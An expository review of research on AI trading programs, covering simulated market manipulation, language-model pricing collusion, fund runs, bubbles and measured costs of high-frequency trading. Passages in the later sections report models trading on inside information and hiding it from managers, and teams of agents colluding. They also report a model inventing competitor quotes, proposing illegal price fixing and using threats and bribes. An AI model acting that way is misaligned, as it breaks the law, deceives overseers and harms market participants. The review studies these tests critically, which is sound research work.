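In a 2020 experiment, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to develop trading strategies in a simulated market. Such an algorithm tries many strategies, keeps the best, and combines or slightly changes them to produce the next generation. The market contained trend followers, and the algorithm found a strategy of buying to start a trend and then selling into it. Nobody had listed this as an option or intended the program to manipulate prices. Mizuta concluded that the law might need to require developers to prevent such behaviour.

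### How hard manipulation is to find

Tsaknaki and colleagues asked how much practice a learner needs. Their program trades for 21 steps and has to start and finish with no shares, so it can profit on average only by moving the price. Each order changes the price permanently by

θ × (size of the order)^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. They set δ to 0.1, so large orders move the price only slightly more than small ones. Buying one share in each of 20 steps raises the price by 20θ, while selling all 20 in the last step lowers it by only 1.35θ. There is also a trading cost, which grows with the square of each order and makes large orders expensive. The researchers proved that some strategies are profitable in such a market. They had thus built the opportunity into it, and the question was whether a program could find it.

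The program had two neural networks, one to choose the size of each order and one to estimate the order's long-run payoff. After 500 practice rounds, it bought in the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. The researchers then ran 1,000 new rounds at each of three levels of volatility. At the middle level, the program earned an average of 0.0005 per round in the model's units of money, a small but statistically significant profit.

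A rival method used the correct formulas for the market and estimated the numbers in them from simulated orders. With 500 orders, it lost money on average. With 5,000, it earned about 0.0001 per round at the middle level of volatility, less than the learner. At the lowest level, its estimates were more accurate and it earned 0.0013, while the learner still earned 0.0005. Learning was the better method only when the data were too noisy for good estimates but not so noisy that the opportunity was undetectable.

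The highest level of volatility, 5.6 times the middle one, came from data on Microsoft shares. At that level, no method made a statistically significant profit, not even two that knew every number in the market's formulas. The learner's profit averaged 0.0011 per round, but individual results varied by about 0.04. With that much variation, a firm would need about 6,200 rounds to be reasonably confident that the profit was real. If each round took 0.39 of a trading day, the length the researchers assume for an order, 6,200 rounds would take nearly ten years.

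Two features of the experiment make it weaker evidence of discovery than its results suggest. One is the reward formula, which gives the program credit for buying:

reward = price × amount bought − trading cost

The program's immediate reward is highest when it buys, whatever happens to the price later. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term in the reward formula, the program learned to sell first. The rule that it must end with no shares then forces the opposite trade in the last step. So the formula and this rule produce much of the pattern of buying and then selling. The program still had to learn to keep its orders small, since buying the maximum amount at every step would have led to a large loss.

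The other is the value of δ. The researchers calibrated their market with 2005 estimates by Robert Almgren and colleagues, who found from real orders that δ was about 0.9 for lasting price changes. With δ at 0.9, the formula for the best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed gives orders of less than a millionth of a share per step, leaving practically nothing to exploit. Price impact may be less regular in some real markets, and a program could look for the exceptions. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary share trading offers an opportunity like the one the researchers created.

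Trend followers are a more plausible weakness because they exist in real markets and manipulators can exploit them without an unusual price formula. Mizuta's algorithm and Dou's planning programs both exploited them.

### Laws that look for intent

US futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the order is executed. US antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices, but not high prices alone. Goldstein argues that such rules fit learning programs badly because the programs can maintain a joint scheme without communication or intent.

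The operator's intent may be just as hard to prove. An engineer who asked for profit within risk limits may not know that the program has learned to place orders and cancel them. A bubble like the simulated one would be harder to prosecute than spoofing, because every order is real and the first ones follow genuinely good news. A pension fund that buys many shares after the same news could also prompt trend followers to buy. Laws take intent into account partly to distinguish such purchases from manipulation.

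The EU's Market Abuse Regulation doesn't always require intent. It covers a firm's trades and orders if they are likely to give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, even if a program chose them. This closes part of the gap for manipulation, though a regulator still has to show that a price was artificial, which requires estimating what it would otherwise have been. The gap remains for collusion, because European law also looks for some form of coordination between firms.

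A regulator could also test a trading program in a way that it can't test a person, by running a copy on slightly altered market data and observing whether it cancels its large orders whenever somebody is about to trade with them. If it does so thousands of times, the purpose of the orders is fairly clear, whatever the engineer intended. The test requires the version that placed the orders, which the firm may not have kept if the program continues to learn while it trades.

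Predicting how programs will respond to a new rule may be harder than judging what they did. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), a conference discussion, the finance professor Thierry Foucault described simulations in which pricing algorithms failed to reach competitive prices. The researchers could easily describe what the algorithms did but struggled to predict or explain it. Foucault sees this as a general problem for policy, because regulators who change a market's rules need to know how traders will react. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest building the ban on manipulation into the program through its reward or explicit constraints. That would require a definition precise enough for a program to calculate, and a learning program may find profitable behaviour that the definition doesn't cover.

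### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Goldstein considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. People may behave differently in an experiment, so Goldstein worries less about whether results hold outside the laboratory when the subjects are programs.

This is a good argument for Q-learning programs, but it would be less convincing for a trader built on a language model, which may recognise a test from its wording. It also does not show whether the simulated market resembles a real one, and the results on manipulation depend heavily on the market. In the bubble example, changing only how strongly trend followers react turned a profit of $600 into a loss of $600.

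The trend followers are the most questionable part of the simulation. They follow a fixed rule and return for each new bubble, even though they lose money in every one. Real investors who kept losing this way would run out of money or change their strategy. But buying shares that have recently risen has earned good average returns in many real markets, so trend followers might well continue if bubbles were only occasional. New investors could also replace those who gave up. A manipulator that took too much money from trend followers would drive away the traders it depends on, which might limit the size of bubbles without preventing them.

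Real speculators also face more capable opponents. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the most sophisticated people with private information always earn more than programs that learn only from prices. Even people who ignore what prices reveal earn more than these programs when there is enough noise trading. As more programs adopt the same learned strategy, each one's profit falls towards zero.

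These results count against the idea that learning programs will outwit everyone else, but they don't rule out manipulation. Each AI trader in the mathematical model is too small to affect the price, and the asset's value in one period is unrelated to its value in the next, so nobody can build up a bubble. Dou and colleagues deliberately removed market power to study learning by itself. In the planning simulations, the programs have market power and private information. A large firm with both would be better placed than the AI traders in the mathematical model, though it might still meet a rival that recognised the scheme and sold first.

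*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) placed deep-learning investors in a simulated market calibrated to have realistic patterns in returns, where their own trades moved prices. The programs behaved broadly like an ideal investor who knew exactly how the market worked, though their responses could be too small. This supports the view that learning programs can account for their own effect on prices in a fairly realistic market, which manipulation requires, but the aim was to exploit predictable returns, not to create bubbles.

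A stricter test of the planning result would let the trend followers learn from their losses and add a third speculator trained separately from the others. If bubbles still formed, that would greatly strengthen the case that real firms' programs could produce them.

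## Tests of traders built on language models

An operator can state the objective of a trader built on a language model in a sentence, such as "maximise total profit over all periods", instead of a formula. But the model's developer has already trained it, first to predict human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly. Any tendencies left by that training can also affect its trades. A surprising trade could therefore come from the operator's instructions, from the habits of human investors described in its training text, or from an aim that training produced by accident.

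In slides about a simulated stock market, the finance researcher Lopez-Lira reports that language-model traders follow the strategy in their prompt even when it loses money. He also reports that they try to make a profit only if instructed to.

Images in the prompt can also affect how much risk a model takes. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images unrelated to the payoffs and then asked them to choose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' stated estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good. An operator who checked only those estimates would have missed the effect. The shift is a tendency rather than a goal, since nothing suggests that the models took more risk in order to achieve something.

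### High prices without a cartel

Several research teams have found that language models keep prices above the competitive level when they set prices for rival firms. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, asked whether anything stops these models from undercutting each other. Researchers can't tell from high prices alone, because a model that misjudges its market may also charge too much.

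They used two simulated markets. One was the pricing game in which Calvano and colleagues had found collusion. The other was a trading market much like Dou and colleagues', with two informed traders, but here the market maker simply sets the price in proportion to the total of all orders:

price = λ × total order

trader's profit = (value − price) × trader's order

With a standard amount of noise trading, competing traders each order 0.71 shares for every $1 of value. Members of a cartel order 0.53 shares and earn 12.5% more.

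In the prompt, Tran and Yu described the market in plain words and told the model to earn the highest total profit over all periods. They showed it the last 30 periods and its own note from the period before, and they never mentioned collusion or punishment. They tested thirteen models this way across the two markets, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Tran and Yu tested how a rival would react to cheating by copying a running market, including each model's history and notes and all future random draws. In the copy, they forced one model to cheat for a single period. If both firms charge 1.81, for example, they might cut one firm's price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. A firm that only maximises its current profit would also lower its price, by roughly 30–45% of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore counted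 a reaction as punishment only if it was larger than that and the cheating didn't pay. The test did detect punishment when they instructed traders to punish, and among Q-learning programs in the pricing game.

No language-model trader punished a rival without being instructed to. Only 2 of 140 tests in the trading market were positive, no more than chance would produce. Yet some of these traders looked like members of a cartel. The table shows results for two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at three levels of noise trading. Orders are in shares per $1 of value, and the collusion measure is 0 for competition and 1 for a cartel.

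| Noise trading | Order under competition | Order in a cartel | Qwen3-8B's order | Collusion measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard amount | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| Twice the standard amount | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

With more noise trading, an informed trader can buy more without moving the price much, so it should place larger orders. Qwen3-8B barely changed its orders, so the same pair of traders seems fiercely competitive when there is little noise trading and more restrained than a cartel when there is a lot. GPT-5.5 adjusted its orders and stayed close to the competitive level.

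Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the pricing game by ten. This doesn't change the game's economics, but it changed the scores of six of the seven agents they tested this way. Only one of nine pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts, matching them in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level.

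The models' written responses were a poor guide to their actions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models did so in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated. A supervisor who searched their notes for threats would have raised many false alarms.

### What further training teaches

Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged so much that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. After training against copies of itself, it set its price 0.50 above cost whatever its rival charged, which was close to the competitive price. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that always copied its last price, because the rival would match any cut, and to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting it.

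The model trained against the copying rival and the model trained against the undercutting rival then each competed against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The models trained against the copying rival never reacted to a 10% price cut, so a firm could gain by making one. In only four of nine training runs, the models trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut and the firm that made it lost money. Even in those runs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

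None of the language models learned to wage a price war on its own, although doing so would have been profitable against the undercutting rival. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried a price war at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned the strategy but mostly used it only in situations like those where they had forced it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience.

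Both kinds of pair are equally expensive for customers at first, but as with the Q-learning programs, high prices should last longer where rivals respond to a price cut. The risk seems greatest if competing firms use the same model, because the model's habit of matching its rival's prices kept prices high only when the rival was a copy of the same model.

Tran and Yu warn that their results are not evidence that deployed systems are safe. They trained only small models and tested few leading models. They also forced each deviation for only one period, so a model that punishes only repeated deviations could have passed.

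### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

A working paper from the European Central Bank by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, *Ex Machina*, compares Q-learning programs with language models in a game about runs on a fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to leave early. Each investor who leaves receives 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, which hurts those who stay:

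payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number who leave, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody leaves, 1.00 when 20 leave and 0.79 when all 29 other active investors leave.

In theory, investors should leave when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between these values, an investor should stay if enough others do and leave otherwise. Any withdrawal when θ is above 0.5 is wasteful, because the investors would earn more if they all stayed.

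The Q-learning programs played 500,000 rounds. When the fund's return was certain, they all left if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above, so there were few wasteful withdrawals. Anand and colleagues then made the return risky, so that the fund's investments doubled in value with probability θ and otherwise became worthless. The average payoff was unchanged, so an investor who maximises average profit should behave as before, but the programs left whenever θ was below about 0.85. At a θ of 0.8, they took 1 each when they could have earned an average of 1.6 by all staying.

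The cause is the same kind of learned caution that made Dou and colleagues' traders hold back in noisy markets. Each default lowers a program's estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth. At a θ of 0.8, five defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The chance of this in any five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but training includes thousands of rounds at each value of θ. After such a run, the program leaves and rarely tries staying again. Its departure lowers the payoff for those who remain.

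This behaviour appeared late in training. At a θ of 0.8, the programs first learned to stay, and many reversed only after much more training. Giving new experience less weight delayed the reversal, in some cases beyond the end of the run. In a shorter test, the programs would have seemed to behave well. An operator who lets a program keep learning after deployment could face the same problem without changing the objective.

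The 30 language-model investors were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1. Each received the same prompt and made a single decision. Making the return risky had almost no effect on them, because they worked out the average payoff correctly. They also calculated how many withdrawals would make staying unprofitable, such as 20 when θ is 0.6.

The language-model traders coordinated less well than the Q-learning programs when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77. Some copies stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others left because they expected the rest to play safe, assumed that each would leave with a probability of one half, or prepared for the worst case. Each of these approaches was reasonable, but the prompt gave the copies no common basis for predicting one another. The Q-learning programs had reached a common rule through repeated play.

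Less precise information helped. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all predicted that the others would leave below some threshold. They then used the theoretical threshold, about 0.57 with these numbers.

Both kinds of investor had the same objective, to earn as much as possible, and produced wasteful runs without any goal of their own. The Q-learning result is more relevant to slow damage because programs that behave this way would repeatedly withdraw from sound funds, forcing the funds to sell assets at a loss each time. The language-model result comes from one model that made one decision with no experience of earlier runs.

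### Bubbles and the wording of the prompt

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested fourteen language models in a market where the correct price was known. Twenty copies of a model each started with 100 in cash and four shares. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, and the experimenters bought back every share at that price after 20 rounds. They gave the traders this value in the prompt and asked them to maximise their final wealth.

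Averaged over all models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. Copies of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the price almost exactly at 14, while GPT-4o mini and the older Llama 3.1 70B typically missed it by more than 10. A newer version wasn't always better, since the typical error was 5.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The traders expected recent price rises to continue, as many people do. During bubbles, their notes more often described plans to buy overpriced shares and resell them later. This can be a sensible way to maximise final wealth, so the bubbles are not evidence that the models had stopped following their instructions.

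Ouyang and Sui then added one instruction to every trader's prompt. The table gives the average price for some of these additions.

| Addition to the prompt | Average price (true value 14) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.96 |
| Believe that a new era has begun | 22.53 |
| Chase recent price trends | 22.28 |
| Rely less on recent price trends | 15.44 |
| Anchor on the share's value | 14.73 |
| Worry more about losses | 14.09 |

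The paper's text describes these numbers as scores for the traders' reasoning, but those scores range only from 0 to 1, so the numbers are almost certainly prices. Telling traders to anchor on the share's value removed about three-quarters of the overpricing. Making them more averse to losses reduced it further, although economists usually treat loss aversion as a bias. Fewer than half of the twenty instructions designed to calm the market had a clear effect.

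The researchers suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in the prompts of trading systems. Their experiment gave the same instruction to every trader, but a real firm that makes money from bubbles would have a reason to leave it out. In some of the markets that mixed different models, those that tended to cause bubbles pulled the price up for models that otherwise priced well.

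Results were more reassuring in an earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), where language-model traders kept prices close to the asset's value and produced smaller bubbles than people do. The choice of models alone could explain why the two experiments' results differ, given how widely the fourteen models varied.

Much smaller changes to a prompt than these instructions also affect what models do. Tran and Yu gave Qwen3-8B the same facts about the trading market in four wordings. When it traded alone in a market with little noise, its average order ranged from 0.66 to 1.32 shares per $1 of value, although the best order was 0.50. They also added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 already trained pricing models, and 12 of them kept charging that price instead of the one they had learned. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention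 of funds and money from the fund game, fewer investors left. They suspect that financial language triggers a caution that the model learned from human ratings.

An operator can therefore change a language-model trader's behaviour just by changing its prompt, without retraining it. But a test with one prompt is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with another, and a stray number in a news feed might change its behaviour as much as a deliberate instruction.

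### Profit by forbidden means

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published a test of whether a language-model trader would break the law under pressure. Fortune (2023) described the scenario, in which a trader called Alpha works for a fictional firm and learns of a merger before the public does. Alpha at first decides that trading on the information would be too risky. A user then warns that the firm may not survive a coming downturn and adds, "We're all counting on you." Alpha buys the shares and later tells its manager that it based the decision on market information and internal discussion.

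Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the test on seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. None of the prompts told the models to use or hide the private information. They also tested teams of three copies, in which one gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported to the manager.

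| | Single trader | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on inside information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those, concealed it in the report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, still concealed it when the manager asked | 96.5% | 99.8% |

Working in a team made the illegal trade much more likely but had little effect on concealment, which was already common. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams made the trade in 95.6% of runs, compared with 41.5% for single traders. Under that pressure, ethical instructions restrained single traders far more effectively than they restrained teams. Given those instructions, teams still made the trade and kept up the deception to the end in 80% of runs.

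Onyame and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, then training them further with a smaller, honest model as a guide. The share of runs in which a single trader traded and deceived to the end fell from 31% to 6%, and the share for teams fell from 62% to 15%.

These rates apply to open models much weaker than the leading ones of 2026. The traders also faced a scripted crisis and were given the tempting information directly, so the rates don't show how often a working trading system would break the law.

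Gizmodo reported in July 2026 on a test in which the firm Andon Labs had several models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made the most money. It invented quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers. It also noted that price fixing is illegal under US antitrust law, but later proposed it to the other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused and argued that Claude should be disqualified, and Claude then tried threats and bribes. Since Claude had already noted that price fixing was illegal, a better explanation of the law would probably not have been enough to prevent the proposal.

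A system can also use language to manipulate a market without understanding what it is doing. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a reinforcement-learning trader to a small language model. The trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1, which the language model turned into a social-media post ranging from extremely negative to extremely positive. Another program bought or sold according to the mood of the posts. The trader was rewarded only for the growth of its portfolio and had no information about what the number from −1 to 1 did.

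The trader's average profit rose 50% with the posts switched on, from about $533 to $803 per run. Byrd concludes that the trader had learned to influence the other program through the posts. But profits varied by thousands of dollars between runs, and if the runs are independent, the gain is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The program that read the posts also lost only about $2 more per run than before, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as the recorded orders that filled the rest of the market and couldn't react to manipulation.

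### Whether any trader had a goal of its own

In most of these tests, the traders pursued the aims they had been given. The fund investors and the traders in the bubble experiments followed their instructions, sometimes with bad results for the group. Alpha and Claude Opus 5 used illegal means to try to save the firm or make money. Onyame and colleagues call the insider trade a "misaligned action", but they measured whether the trader broke a rule, which doesn't show that its aim differed from its operator's.

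Concealment comes closest to evidence of a separate goal. A manager wants honest reports, and a trader that hides how it made its money could be protecting itself. But hiding the trade also protects the profit the prompt asked for, and the models may have continued the story by acting as people accused of insider trading often do. Single traders with ethical instructions rarely kept up the deception, which suggests the prompt mattered more than any fixed aim.

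A stronger test would make hiding the trade cost the firm money. The experimenters could tell the trader that the firm will keep the profit and punish nobody if the trader reports the trade honestly, but will lose the profit otherwise. A trader that only served the firm would then report the trade. If it still hid the trade in many different scenarios, that would be much better evidence that it had a goal of its own.

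### How long the tests lasted

Supervisors worry that an agent's objective may drift over time, but these tests were too short to detect that. The insider-trading test ends after one trade and a few questions. Each language model in the fund game made one decision, and Ouyang and Sui's market lasted 20 rounds.

Public trading contests last longer, but they mostly measure profit. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes Alpha Arena, in which the start-up Nof1 had eight leading AI systems compete in four contests. In this and similar contests, most systems lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions. A trader that keeps losing money runs out of capital, which limits the damage it can do, and traders that decide differently are less likely to crowd into the same trades. Neither limit would last if the models became better at trading and firms all chose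 the best one.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six models on past market periods, including the crash of 2020 and the decline of 2022. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained, and a simple trend-following rule earned more than any of the models. In 2022 all six lost less than a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but only because they held fewer shares. Even a year of trading was too short to tell most of the models apart. The paper advises operators to limit exposure both in the prompt and in the trading account, where the limit holds however the model interprets its instructions.

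Because those prices were historical, the models' orders couldn't make markets worse for anyone else. Tran and Yu's markets did respond to the models, for up to 200 periods, or most of a trading year if each period were a day. But their trading market drew a new asset value in each period, so mispricing could not build up over time, and it included no companies whose cost of capital could rise because of mispricing.

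## Statistical studies of live markets

Real markets have produced decades of records on how automated trading programs have affected costs and prices. Most of these programs probably followed written rules, so the evidence on automation in general is much better than the evidence on programs that learn.

### Cheaper trading

Trading became cheaper as computers took it over, but the two trends could have had separate causes. The best-known attempt to test whether computerized trading lowered the cost uses a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until then, clerks typed in the best buying and selling prices by hand. A system called autoquote began to publish these prices automatically whenever an order changed them, which gave trading programs much faster feedback. The exchange started with six large stocks on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the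 rest on 27 May.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008, final version 2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld compared stocks that already had autoquote with stocks still waiting for it. Anything that moved the whole market on a given day affected both groups. They couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages relative to the value traded. Among the most active stocks, message traffic rose by about 50% with autoquote, far more than a change in human behaviour could plausibly explain.

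The study measured trading costs by the effective half-spread, the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best quotes. For the largest fifth of companies, the half-spread fell by 0.17 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%), or 17 cents on a $10,000 purchase. That was roughly a twentieth of the 2001–2005 average of 3.67 basis points. The results for smaller companies were less clear, perhaps because most of them switched on the last day and left few others to compare them with.

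The market makers also kept more money. Hendershott and colleagues split the half-spread into two parts:

effective half-spread = market maker's revenue + loss to better-informed traders

Autoquote reduced the second part by more than it reduced the total, so the first part grew. Programs could withdraw outdated quotes before other traders exploited them, and their operators kept some of the savings. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that competition among algorithms was weak at first because good ones took time and money to build, so there were few of them. The autoquote comparison ends in July 2003, two months after the last stocks switched, which is too early to show whether competition later passed the rest of the savings on to customers. In their longer 2001–2005 dataset, market makers earned less per trade as algorithmic trading in a stock increased, but that is only a correlation.

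*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent long-run evidence. It distinguishes fast traders who supply liquidity, by posting quotes for others to accept, from those who demand it, by accepting other people's quotes. The researchers used Nasdaq data that identify the fast traders in 120 stocks in 2009 to train a model to recognise both activities from public figures such as the number of trades. They then applied the model to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in fast supply was associated with 28% lower spreads, and the same increase in fast demand was associated with 38% higher spreads.

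The study used each stock's earlier share price to get closer to cause and effect. US quotes usually move in steps of one cent, which is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share. The relatively large step on a low-priced share rewards whoever posts a quote first, which attracts fast liquidity suppliers. Quotes on a high-priced share go out of date after smaller changes in value, which attracts fast traders who trade against outdated quotes. If the share price affects spreads only in these ways, it can be used to estimate the effect of fast trading on spreads.

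The two estimates are less independent than they look, because the researchers used share price to estimate each effect separately. Higher-priced shares tend to have more fast demand and less fast supply, so this method gives the two estimates opposite signs whatever the true effects are. If expensive shares have wider spreads for some other reason, the results will wrongly suggest that fast demand widens spreads and fast supply narrows them. A different statistical method that estimated both effects together also gave opposite signs, which is better evidence that the two effects differ.

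Fast market makers also stayed in the market during the pandemic, despite fears that they would all leave in a long crisis. Spreads still roughly tripled in March 2020 before returning to normal by May, while the estimated share of trading in which fast traders supplied liquidity rose by about 13%.

### The cost of the race for speed

Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Since then, trading firms have spent heavily to become faster by millionths of a second. For example, when a US share index jumps, a market maker in London may still be offering a related share at £10.00 when it is now worth £10.01. Fast traders race to buy it before the market maker can cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so somebody wins even if everyone reacts at the same moment. Market makers charge all their customers a wider spread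 to cover their losses from these races.

Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race, because they don't record orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The UK regulator had requested these records, which cover the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

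The researchers counted an event as a race if at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this limit by adding the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the fastest reaction they had observed, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

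Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The average race was worth about £2, and the winner was most often 5–10 microseconds ahead. Races accounted for 22% of the value traded in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

Profits from races amount to a cost of 0.53 basis points on the value of all other trades. Traders paid an effective spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would cost 17% less without races. They estimate annual profits from races at about £60 million for UK shares and $5 billion for shares worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. To calculate it, they assumed that other exchanges resemble London's in the autumn of 2015.

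A fund that replaces all its shares once a year and pays this cost on every sale and purchase loses about 0.01% of its value annually, or 0.3% over thirty years, which a saver would hardly notice. This is still the clearest measured case of slow damage from automated trading. The cost recurs every day without a crash, and no firm can end it alone, because a market maker that stops investing in speed loses money to those that continue.

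A program can take part without planning over a long horizon. It could follow one written rule, such as buying at the old price whenever the index has risen by more than a set amount. The cost comes from a profit objective combined with the exchange's rule that the first message to arrive gets the trade.

Changing that rule could remove the cost. An exchange could collect orders for a short interval and then trade them all at a single price, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would make no difference. But such auctions also have drawbacks. Aldridge describes research on Taiwan's stock exchange, which had cut the interval between its auctions to five seconds by 2014 and switched to continuous trading in 2020. After the switch, shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, although individual investors lost more in the smaller ones.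 Auctions every few thousandths of a second would still prevent most races and should delay prices much less than Taiwan's did.

### Whether programs discourage research

A second possible cost is that fewer investors study companies. If programs can detect an informed investor's orders and trade ahead of them, research becomes less profitable and prices may contain less information. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested this by examining how much of a company's news was already in its share price before the company announced it. The measure is

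jump ratio = price change around the announcement / price change from a month before until just after it

with both changes adjusted for movements in the wider market. If a share gains 4% in the month before an earnings report and another 6% when the report appears, the ratio is 6/10 = 0.6. A higher ratio means that investors had discovered less beforehand. In 54,879 observations, each covering one stock in one quarter, a typical increase in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices by 9–13%.

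Weller used the earlier share price to separate cause from correlation, and Ibikunle and colleagues adopted the method. In their longer dataset, the same increase raised the jump ratio by 18% when it was in fast demand and lowered it by 9% when it was in fast supply. Their published coefficients confirm that both estimates reflect the same relationship between share price and the jump ratio. Multiplying the effect of the share price on fast demand by the effect of fast demand on the ratio gives 0.221 × 0.469 = 0.104. The same calculation for fast supply gives (−0.453) × (−0.229) = 0.104. The data therefore show that the prices of more expensive shares reflect less news before it is announced. Attributing this to fast trading requires assuming that the share price affects the ratio only through fast trading.

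The average jump ratio rose from about 0.42 in the early 2010s to about 0.60 in 2019, which would mean a large loss of early information. Fast demand grew from 27% to 31% of trading over roughly the same period. But Ibikunle and colleagues point out that disclosure rules, analyst coverage and the growth of index funds could also have contributed. The ratio also fell sharply in 2020.

In an experiment, the US securities regulator widened the price step from one cent to five for shares in randomly chosen smaller companies, which made speed less valuable. According to *Tick Size Tolls* (2018), algorithmic trading fell in those shares and investors did more research before earnings reports. Random selection makes this stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of cheap and expensive shares. But the wider step also changed trading costs and the profits of slower market makers, so the fall in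 algorithmic trading may not explain all of the extra research.

Evidence from Canada suggests the opposite. In *Trading on Long-Term Information*, Garriott and Riordan (2020) used 11 years of Toronto exchange records that identified each trader by an anonymous code. They looked for informed investors by finding accounts that repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before surprising earnings reports. They also identified short-term traders, whose orders predicted price changes over the next five seconds.

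The informed investors earned about C$3 billion before large surprises between 2005 and 2015, at a nearly constant rate. Their profits should have shrunk as trading became faster if the short-term traders had been exploiting them. They spread their orders over weeks, mostly waited for others to accept their quotes, and traded more when uninformed investors were active. The short-term traders tended to sell to them before good news and buy from them before bad news. Stocks with more short-term trading had neither higher nor lower jump ratios, even when Garriott and Riordan used Weller's method.

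The method used to identify informed investors selects those who succeeded, so it could miss people who had given up on research. If many had given up, the group's total trading would probably have fallen, but it didn't fall after the financial crisis. Even so, high profits for investors who do research don't guarantee informative prices. About 80% of the price response to surprising reports came in the week of the report or the week after, because the informed investors were good at hiding their orders.

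Other researchers have found that prices became more informative. In 2016 Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov measured how well differences in companies' share prices predicted differences in their later earnings. For large US companies, predictions three to five years ahead had improved since 1960. Later work by Maryam Farboodi and colleagues found that prices became more informative for large companies but less informative for smaller ones. These results are compatible with Weller's, because the jump ratio measures only how early prices reflect news a few weeks away. The results also cover decades in which much besides automation changed.

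### Better short-term forecasts, worse long-term ones

Computers have also made new kinds of data available, such as satellite pictures of shops' car parks and records of card payments. These data are very useful for forecasting a company's next few months but of little use for forecasting its next five years. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021) argue in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* that when short-term information becomes easier to obtain, forecasters spend more effort on it and less on the long term.

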